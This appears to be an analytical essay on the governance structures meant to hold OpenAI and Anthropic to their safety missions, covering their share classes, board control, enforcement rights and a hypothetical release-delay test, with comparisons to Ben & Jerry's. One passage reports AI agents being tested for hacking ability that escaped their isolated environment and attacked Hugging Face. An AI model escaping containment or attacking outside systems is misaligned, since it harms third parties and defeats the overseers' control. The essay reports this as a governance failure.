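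The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, came out of the negotiations with far more than OpenAI had first offered it. Its stake was worth about $130 billion, and it kept the right to choose the directors of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. But it gave up much of what it held under the 2019 structure. The mission used to take priority in every decision. It now takes priority only on safety and security, and the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation applies to everything else. Investors' profits used to be capped, with any excess going to the nonprofit, but that cap is gone. The nonprofit also lost its reserved right to govern AGI, the technology it was founded to oversee.

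### The Foundation's special shares

The Foundation controls the company through Class N shares, which are unrelated to Anthropic's nearly voteless Class N shares. As long as it holds these shares, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the public benefit stated in its charter, sell the business, create new shares that vote on directors, or amend the charter in ways that specifically harm the Class N holder.

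The Foundation's ownership stake is separate from its power to appoint the board. When the new structure took effect, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft therefore owned slightly more than the Foundation but could not appoint any directors. In the commentary *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) and co-author Orson Aguilar point out that the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still choose the board.

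Investors do have one power over directors, which is to remove them if shareholders with two-thirds of the votes agree. They can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation picks the replacements. Removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would be difficult. The Foundation owned 26% of the shares in October 2025, so if every share carried one vote, its opponents would have needed nine-tenths of the other shares to reach two-thirds. Microsoft could have blocked the attempt by refusing to join. New share issues will shrink the Foundation's stake and make removal somewhat easier.

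The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards the Foundation for favouring speed over caution. The award depends on the price at the end of the 15 years, so a six-month delay would affect it only if OpenAI permanently lost ground to a rival. Still, the warrant gives the Foundation another reason, besides its existing $130 billion stake, to want the company to become enormously valuable.

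### The committee that can stop a release

The Foundation exercises its most direct power over safety through its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company develops and releases models. The committee can order the company to hold back a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit its release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot serve as a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

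The company's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. This is much stricter than the balancing that Delaware law normally requires of a PBC's directors.

Under this rule, a director could still argue that releasing a model early would benefit humanity, because it would speed up medical research or because a less careful rival might otherwise take the lead. OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety and security issue. If the company treated a cut to computing budgets as purely commercial, for example, the committee might have no say in it, even if the cut affected safety research.

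### Who can enforce the conditions

The memorandum with California contains about twenty commitments, and Delaware's conditions are nearly the same. The people who can enforce them are few.

| Condition | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The Foundation's board, and the attorneys general if that board neglects its charitable duty |
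| The company needs the Foundation's approval to change its mission, sell itself or create new voting shares | The Foundation's board by refusing, and the attorneys general in court |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The Foundation by replacing directors, and the attorneys general under their agreements |
| The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | The Foundation under its contract with the company, and the attorneys general if the committee neglects its duty |
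| The committee's chair and one other Foundation director have no seat on the company's board | The attorneys general |
| The company reports publicly on its mission every year, and its leaders meet the attorneys general regularly | The attorneys general |
| Both headquarters stay in California | California's attorney general |

The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its Class N rights. California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal. The attorneys general cannot veto the change, so one who objected would have to persuade a court within three weeks or try to undo the change later. Disputes under the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

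Users, employees and the public cannot enforce any of these promises. They can complain to an attorney general and hope for action. Voters in Delaware and California elect the two attorneys general, so the officials who represent humanity answer to the residents of two American states. The California memorandum reflects this. It cites the thousands of jobs OpenAI has created in the state, and one of its conditions is that the company stay there. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists that commitment alongside the protection of charitable assets and the priority of safety. Keeping OpenAI's offices in San Francisco benefits Californians but makes little difference to most of humanity.

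### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, tried to enforce the original mission himself. His lawsuit accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the charity he had helped found and pay for. He also owned a competitor, xAI, which had given up its own public benefit status.

In May 2026 a California jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late. The verdict therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed the mission, and the case did not change the Foundation or its Class N shares. It also left the attorneys general as the only outsiders with a clear right to hold the Foundation to its purpose.

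The trial did make OpenAI's leaders answer questions under oath. Kolter testified on 12 May that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up others. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the transcript, notes that the public still does not know when or why these delays happened.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave less reassuring testimony. Asked whether the nonprofit had its own staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. He may only have meant that the charity does not run a laboratory. But the attorneys general had agreed to the new structure on the understanding that the charity would supervise the company's safety decisions.

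### The same people on both boards

The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but this power is of little use if the Foundation's directors would be dismissing themselves. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The overlap also means the Foundation does not have to rely on second-hand accounts of what the company is doing. The memorandum requires directors who sit on both boards to take yearly training on their separate duties, and the company's own compliance officer helps provide that training.

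Kolter was the only Foundation director without a company seat until 9 September 2026, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment met the condition for a second such director about six weeks before the deadline. But the Foundation's other nine directors also sit on the company's board, so the Foundation cannot replace that board unless some of its own members agree.

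Some of the nine directors have business interests that could affect their judgement. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the agreement, reports that Altman has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner, and two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers. The report card calls the pattern self-dealing. These interests do not prove that OpenAI overpaid or favoured anyone, but the company's board decides which of its own members count as independent.

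Critics already doubted the nonprofit's control when OpenAI completed the restructuring. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the company. Altman's brief dismissal is an obvious counterexample, and Kolter has since testified to two more. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* took the middle view that the nonprofit still had formal control but its directors largely deferred to Altman.

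### The first year under the agreement

OpenAI and the attorneys general say the arrangement keeps the company governed by its mission. Jennings said it requires "primacy for safety and security". They were explaining a deal they had just made, so their statements are good evidence of its terms but not of how it works in practice. The critics have examined a year of conduct, but many had campaigned against the restructuring, and they also lack access to the Foundation's private decisions.

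The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed each commitment and found that OpenAI was complying with several of the most important ones. The Foundation still held its Class N shares, the mission in the charter was unchanged, and the committee had used its power to delay models. According to the report card, too, OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not their intent.

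The report card also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. OpenAI did drop the word from a description of its mission, but the legal purpose that Not For Private Gain quoted before the restructuring, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", did not contain it. The criticism that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years is more serious, because the committee relies on such teams to alert it to risks.

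The Foundation has few people of its own to check what the company tells it. In September it had hired people to give away money, but it had no chief executive and no publicly known staff for overseeing the company. The members of the Safety and Security Committee are part-time directors. The memorandum entitles the Foundation to staff and resources from the company free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The board could therefore vote to require an adequate safety staff, though most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

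An accident in the summer of 2026 showed the harm that weak supervision can cause. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

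OpenAI says the Safety and Security Committee is overseeing its investigation. It has not said whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs in June. The committee's authority covers development as well as release, so it could have stopped the tests if it had known about them. California's attorney general is investigating the incident, and federal consumer-protection officials have demanded documents about the company's safety incidents.

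The Foundation has a clearer public record as a donor. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, mostly on health, AI's economic effects and protection against AI's risks. That is about 0.5% of its stake, which had grown to nearly $200 billion by September 2026. American law requires a private foundation to spend about 5% a year, or roughly $10 billion in this case. The Foundation is exempt from that rule and cannot easily sell shares in a private company, but so far humanity has received a small part of the wealth that OpenAI holds in humanity's name.

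### The planned share sale

By July 2026 OpenAI had filed initial paperwork for an IPO. According to Bracy, the OpenAI Foundation would be the first American charity of its type to take a company it controls public. Bracy's coalition asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, to pause the offering or attach conditions to it until OpenAI disclosed how the Foundation's control might affect investors.

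Altman said in September that OpenAI would not list in 2026. He told Fortune that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" given the public alarm over AI safety (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Safety and money may both have been reasons for the delay. In June, months before that alarm, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was considering a delay in the hope of a $1 trillion valuation.

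By 1 December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027. It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a $1.25 trillion valuation, after its September plan to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more attracted too little interest, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Investors who cannot appoint a director can still decline to buy shares. The Foundation's Class N rights have no expiry date, but Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that these rights and the safety committee's contractual powers will continue after the listing.

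### The delay test

Suppose OpenAI's safety team asks for the two-quarter delay, which would cost $4 billion in revenue. Unlike the safety teams at Meta and SpaceX, it could take the request to a Safety and Security Committee with the power to order the delay even if Altman objected. The company's directors would not be allowed to consider the $4 billion. A shareholder who sued over the lost revenue would have an even weaker case than at an ordinary PBC, because the charter forbids the directors to put that revenue first.

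Kolter's testimony makes it plausible that the committee would order some delay. It is harder to judge whether it would order a six-month one, because the length of the earlier delays is not public. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its training after finding that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, but it restarted its largest training run ten days after announcing the slowdown. Six months would be about eighteen times as long, and $4 billion is a fifth of what OpenAI was trying to raise that winter.

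If Altman objected, he could appeal to the Foundation's full board, where he and his fellow company directors have nine of the eleven votes. The board could change the committee's membership or powers, though it would have to notify California's attorney general before materially changing its powers. The employees who forced the board to retreat in 2023 would also have more to lose now, because they own ordinary shares with no cap on their value, and a long delay could postpone the listing that would let them sell.

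The committee could also refuse the safety team's request, or never hear of it. If somebody told the attorneys general in time, they could then ask a court to decide whether the Foundation's directors had neglected their duty. California holds regular meetings with the Foundation's directors every six months and with the company's executives every three months. OpenAI could finish a model, reject the request and release the model between meetings.

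## Anthropic: a trust that elects most directors, and founders who hold most votes

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) whose trustees elect four of the company's seven directors. The trustees do not sit on the board and have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's co-founders control most of the other shareholder votes. Investors who bought shares when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 have a claim on its profits but cannot outvote the founders.

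### How the lawyers designed the trust

Documents from an early Anthropic funding round in 2021 provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would begin electing directors in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the plan and improve it, and the committee became a trust.

In October 2023, Morley, Berger and Simmerman described the trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They had designed and drafted it as Anthropic's outside counsel, and Berger and Simmerman's law firm later worked on the share sale too. Their account is a good guide to what Anthropic intended, but not an independent one.

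Most trusts hold property for named people, who can sue a trustee who neglects them. The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so its trustees serve a goal instead. That goal, like the company's own, is to combine profit with the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Humanity is not a beneficiary in the legal sense and cannot sue the trustees. The trust agreement gives that right to the company they oversee and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough of it for long enough. By contrast, two elected attorneys general can take OpenAI's foundation to court.

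Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, as the directors of a nonprofit hospital often do. Under the 2023 terms, they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Each trustee serves a one-year term. Morley and colleagues present this as a form of accountability because the trustees must keep re-evaluating one another. But Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that trustees may renew their terms without limit, so a trustee who satisfies the others can stay indefinitely.

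The trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company may refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding an expense far greater than the benefit to the trust. It must also notify the trustees before certain major steps. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier charter, puts the notice period for a transfer of half the voting power at five calendar days, which gives trustees with other jobs little time to meet, take advice and replace a director.

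The trust's main power is to elect and remove directors, and Anthropic introduced it in stages. The trustees would first elect one of five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with few people to consult, while a mature one affects more outsiders and needs more checks. It wanted the trustees to prepare for extreme events, for instance by giving the company's leaders reasons to test new models for catastrophic risks instead of putting early release above everything else. It did not expect them to interfere in ordinary business.

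### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's public offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous offering, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Zinner reports that seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same time. These investors gained little control over the company. Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, and the classes that confer control carry no claim on profits.

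| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes, the same as Class A |
| F | The founders' company, which holds the only share | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The LTBT, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
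| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%. Their combined stakes were worth roughly $400 billion at the offering price, but neither company can vote its Class N shares on general matters. If they sell to an unrelated buyer, the shares become Class A shares with votes. Both companies also supply Anthropic with computing power, and Zinner points out that suppliers have rights under their contracts that their shares do not give them. The contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner adds that the existence of these rights does not prove that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

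*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a Public Benefit Fund set up by Anthropic holds roughly another 5% of the company as 846.8 million Class N shares. These were worth about $70 billion at the offering price of $83. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. If the founders keep these pledges, people outside the company will receive a large part of its wealth but will not gain a say in how it develops AI.

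### Why new shares do not dilute the founders

The founders' company, Founder LLC, has seven members: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. Founder LLC's single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, no matter how many Class A shares exist.

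Suppose investors hold 1,000 Class A shares with one vote each. The Class F share then casts about 1,004 votes, which is 50.1% of 2,004. If Anthropic sells 1,000 more Class A shares, the Class F share casts about 2,008 votes out of 4,008, which is still 50.1%. Founders with ordinary ten-vote shares don't gain votes when their company sells new shares. If they held 100 of 190 votes and the company sold another 90 one-vote shares, they would have 100 of 280 votes, or 36%, and would lose control.

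The founders' share of Anthropic's stock is much smaller than their share of its votes. Each holds about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. At the offering's $1.5 trillion valuation, that is about 1.3% of the company, or a little over 9% for all seven. An August report put Dario Amodei's stake slightly higher, at about 2%, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the founders vote these shares too, and that Amodei votes the shares of two charities. Their total share of the votes therefore exceeds 50.1%.

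Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of these shares and still have a say over the Class F vote. That founder would have about 4.8 million shares left, worth $400 million at the offering price. If only three founders remained and each had given away that much, they would own less than 0.1% of Anthropic but still control a majority of its general votes.

A majority of Founder LLC's members decides how to cast the Class F vote. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of the seven can therefore control it. If only three members remained, two would be enough. If the members cannot form a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. Anthropic justifies the arrangement by calling the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The seven do not include Benjamin Mann, whom people often describe as a co-founder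 and who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021.

The Class F share lapses if Founder LLC goes 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders as members. Like Meta and Alphabet, Anthropic has set no expiry date, so its founders could keep the share for decades, but they cannot pass control to their heirs indefinitely.

### How the seven board seats divide

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can choose the whole board. At Anthropic, the general vote elects only three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four through its Class T share. Before the listing, common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi. The founders, who hold a majority of the general vote, now decide all three seats, so investors have lost the one Anthropic created for them in 2023.

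The trust has a majority on the board only if it fills all four of its seats. In early October 2026 it had filled three, with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell; loops infers that the trust did. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps, a software executive, resigned in May.

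That left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had all voted to delay a model and the other three had voted to release it, Dario Amodei would have decided. With a fourth trust director, the vote could have been four to three for delay.

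Zinner also reports that, according to the final prospectus, one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. If the approver refused, the trust could fill only three of the seven seats on its own, one short of a majority.

This division of power makes some changes harder than at an ordinary PBC. To give up PBC status or sell the company, Anthropic would normally need a proposal from its board, where the trust elects the majority, and then a shareholder vote, which the founders control. An investment fund that bought every Class A share on the market could not force through either change, so the trust and the founders together strongly protect the mission from investors. How well the mission is protected from the founders depends on whether they can get rid of the trust.

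### Who can change or end the trust

The LTBT is a mission guardian, a body that can put a company's mission above its investors' wishes. Investors dislike guardians who are hard to remove, a danger Jesse Fried described to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's lawyers therefore included a supermajority override, which lets a large majority of shareholders change or end the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

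In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust. The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders. They could also agree one with the company's directors, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of those directors. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees, which the lawyers called a "failsafe" that protected stockholders' interests. The required supermajority would rise over time, because Anthropic expected to have less need to correct the design as it gained experience and AI became more powerful.

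Anthropic's 2023 announcement did not give the percentages needed for an override. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, an entry that a language model checked against a source document, gives two alternatives that applied from a year after the phase-in ended in November 2024. One required 85% of the voting power, and the other depended on 75% of the founders' voting stock, so the founders already had a special role before the listing. loops found no override in the charter of October 2026, which required the trust's consent to convert its special share into ordinary stock. loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, and urged the company to release it.

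The listing changed who could use the override. Mowshowitz read the registration statement closely and concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Anthropic created the Class E shares to give employees votes on limited matters, which Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) describes as "specified protections". A report published before the filing had described the employees' shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues and traced the founders' arrangement to the software company Palantir, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).

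Outside investors have little chance of ending the trust against the founders' wishes, because all the Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general votes, short of even a bare majority. If the old 85% threshold applied to the new votes, the founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes in addition to their own 50.1% to end the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can end it without the outside investors if the employees support them.

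The power to override the trust began as a safeguard for stockholders but has thus come to belong mainly to insiders. Investors are less likely to abolish the trust for profit, the danger that most worried its early critics. But the founders run the company that the trust oversees, and they now need only their staff's support to overrule it.

### The trustees and their record

The first trustees were Jason Matheny of the research institute RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures, and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center. By October 2026, Shah, who chairs the trust, was the only one of the five still serving.

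Shah's fellow trustees that month were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty. Anthropic introduced Bernanke as a member of "an independent body that works to hold Anthropic to its mission". He joined in June and Stubbs in October, so half of the trustees had served less than six months when the company listed. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, became a trustee in January 2026 and had left by October.

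The current trustees have reputations that do not depend on Anthropic, which should make it easier for them to disagree with its founders. They have less expertise in AI safety than the first trustees, who included Christiano, a leading researcher in the field. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may suit its formal job of choosing directors. A former central banker can probably tell whether a director is independent and diligent, but would need expert help to judge whether strange behaviour in a new model justified a six-month delay. The trustees have the right to request resources, which they could use to pay for that help.

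The trustees' known record consists of appointments. According to Longterm Wiki, the phase-in of their powers ended in November 2024. Their appointees did not make up a majority of the board until Narasimhan was appointed in April 2026, about 17 months later, and they lost that majority when Kreps resigned the following month. His seat then stayed empty for more than four months, during which Anthropic amended its charter and asked shareholders to approve the founders' special share. For most of the time that the trust could have controlled the board, it had chosen too few directors to do so. The trustees may have had good reasons for the delay, because many people qualified to oversee an AI company have conflicts of interest.

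No public record shows the trustees removing a director or opposing the release of a model, though they may have influenced decisions through private advice. When Robinson left the trust, he said he was impressed by how much the company's commitment to safety "has endured as Anthropic has scaled and evolved". His statement is weak evidence of what happened in private, because Anthropic published it in its own announcement, where a departing trustee was unlikely to criticise the company.

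### The charge that the trust is powerless

The most direct criticism of the trust came before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust on terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Anthropic had therefore not shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. If a few large investors could have quickly abolished the trust, its right to elect directors would have given it little power.

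Anthropic had already given part of its reply in 2023, when it called the trust an experiment, said it was not yet ready to present it as an example for others, and argued that nobody gets such a design perfect on the first attempt. An override let the company correct mistakes. That is a fair reason to have one, particularly because the trustees choose their own successors and nobody else can vote them out, but it did not justify keeping the threshold secret. Without knowing the threshold, the public could not tell whether using the override required nearly all shareholders or only two or three investors.

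The charter partly supports the trust's defenders. The earlier analysis of the certificate concluded that the Class T stock lasts until the trust decides to convert it, and that Anthropic cannot remove the holder's powers before then. The analysis described this reading as so strong that it "seems crazy". But if the trust agreement contains a separate override, shareholders could use it to change the trust without altering the charter's protections.

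Since the listing, the charge has been weaker as it applies to investors. Amazon and Google cannot vote, and Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", so an investor who wanted Anthropic to abandon its mission would have to persuade the founders. The trust also has a legal right to four board seats, which is considerably more than advisory power.

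The charge is still serious where the founders are concerned. The trust matters most if the founders become reckless, or if they mean well but convince themselves that speed is best for humanity. Sarah Kreps, the Cornell professor quoted by Ortutay, worries about "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley, where people believe their work is for the good of humanity. Trustees who consult the founders about new trustees may come to share the founders' outlook. If the trustees resist it, the founders can ask the employees to help overrule them.

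Employees could be a check on such an attempt. Some joined Anthropic because of its stated mission and might refuse to help dismantle the trust. But many also have shares or options that would lose value if the company fell behind. In 2023 OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board, shortly before a sale of their shares. Anthropic's employees could vote, so they would not have to threaten to resign as OpenAI's staff did.

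Trying to override the trust would also embarrass the founders, who have told investors, customers and recruits that it helps keep the company to its mission. Abolishing it would lead the public to ask why. Trustees who are willing to make a dispute public therefore have some influence even over founders who could outvote them.

The trust is strong on two of the five powers needed to hold a company to its purpose, because it can appoint and remove most of the directors. Its right to information is broad but has exceptions. It shares the power to change the rules with people who may be able to act without it. It probably cannot sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit, because its one Class T share falls far short of the 2% or $2 million of stock that Delaware requires. Calling the trust "powerless" is still too strong, because it can change who runs the company if its members are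 alert and the founders do not organise against it.

The trust's position could improve with time. When enough founders leave and the Class F share lapses, the public's Class A votes will decide the three general seats, but the trust will keep its four. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The trustees would still have to fill all four seats, and whoever takes over the founders' part in the override could limit the trust's control.

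### The delay test

If Anthropic's safety team asked for the two-quarter delay, the company could afford to lose the $4 billion in revenue. That is less than 2% of its existing cash plus the roughly $117 billion it expected to keep from the share sales. Its commitments for computing power are much larger. Zinner puts them at roughly $900 billion over many years, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Google can also tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo, although by Zinner's account only $10 billion of Google's promised financing was still to come after the listing. A delay that made Anthropic miss a target might therefore cost it funding as well as sales.

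Dario Amodei could order the delay, and public shareholders could not remove him for it. The directors could, but the trust elects most of them and would have little reason to want him dismissed for being careful. An Anthropic chief executive who wants to wait is about as safe from investors as Zuckerberg is at Meta.

Amodei might not want to wait. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic wrote in its 2023 safety policy that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safeguards. But the company can revise that policy. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing to mean that Anthropic does not intend to slow frontier AI development on its own and thinks the whole industry would have to act together. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Its leaders risked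 revenue over a principle in their dispute with the Pentagon, but they may worry more about a competitor's lead than about losing a customer.

If Amodei refused the request, the safety team could appeal to the board. Four directors chosen by the trust could order the delay over the objections of the other three. OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety questions, whereas Anthropic's directors must balance their company's mission against the shareholders' financial interests and may reasonably disagree about the result. If one of the trust's seats were empty and the board split three to three, the tie-breaking rule in force before the listing would return the decision to Amodei.

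The trustees cannot order a delay themselves. According to Popular AI, Anthropic states in its filing that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They could ask the directors for an explanation and replace those who gave a bad one, but only if they knew about the dispute. Their known rights to advance notice cover transfers of models and shares, and an ordinary product launch may not count as either, so someone on the safety team might have to tell them.

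Even well-informed trustees would need to act quickly. They left Kreps's seat empty for more than four months, and Anthropic could release a finished model in a day. If the trustees installed directors who favoured a delay, the founders could ask employees to help overrule the trust, and both sides would have to persuade the people who had built the model. If the trustees acted only after the release, they could still replace the directors who had allowed it, but customers would already be using the model.

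## Ben & Jerry's, Hershey and Novo Nordisk: mission owners outside AI

OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust are too new to show how a body meant to protect a company's mission behaves over decades, but some older companies have longer records. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, a board that chose its own members received the power to defend the company's social mission against Unilever. The board and Unilever later fought in court. A charitable trust has controlled the chocolate maker Hershey for about a century, and a foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk.

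### The terms of the 2000 merger

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to support progressive causes as well as to make money. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever bought the company the next year. Fried and Reiter recount that Unilever accepted a board it could not dismiss in order to win the sale.

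Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats, one of them with the chief executive. The nine independent directors elected one another, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them. They had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and they decided where the company's charitable money went. They could also stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that a majority of the board reasonably thought inconsistent with the brand.

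Unilever kept control of everything else, including the finances and the choice of chief executive, to whom every employee ultimately reported. The independent directors could forbid certain things, but they depended on Unilever's people to carry out their decisions.

The merger documents defined the mission loosely. They listed eleven priorities, including sustainability, charitable giving and opposition to a growth hormone used in dairy farming. They also allowed the mission to evolve if it stayed consistent with its history. The company's articles called the mission both "progressive" and "nonpartisan".

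For two decades the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. By the board's account, it objected that closing it would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open. The company also released flavours supporting Barack Obama and action on climate change. The directors considered suing Unilever more than once but did not do so.

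### The decision on Israel

In the late 1980s Ben & Jerry's licensed Avi Zinger to make and sell its ice cream in Israel. His sales area included land Israel had occupied in 1967, and from about 2014 campaigners pressed the board to end sales there. Anuradha Mittal, who became the board's chair in 2018, took up their cause. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's said that selling in the occupied territory was "inconsistent with our values" and that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

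The announcement also said that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel through a different arrangement. The chief executive had added that sentence against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position. Israeli law made a partial withdrawal difficult, because a company that sells in Israel may not refuse customers because of where they live.

Fried and Reiter argue that the directors exceeded their mandate because the historical mission concerned issues such as farming and philanthropy, and a stand on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict was hardly nonpartisan. But the mission statement Fried and Reiter quote also commits the company to eliminating injustices in "international communities", and the directors could fairly have cited that commitment. A mission to benefit humanity is even more open to conflicting readings.

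Unilever faced divestment over a decision it had opposed. More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts these holdings at almost $1 billion, less than 1% of Unilever's value.

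The fall in Unilever's share price was larger but is harder to blame on the board. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value within a very short period, but that it also published disappointing results at about that time. Gioino gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, when still more events could have affected the price. Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022, but he had also recently failed to buy a large consumer health business, and an activist investor, Nelson Peltz, had joined Unilever's board.

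### How Unilever got around the board

Zinger, a licensee whose contract was about to expire, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by transferring to him the rights he needed to run the business indefinitely in Israel and the occupied territory, including rights to the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names.

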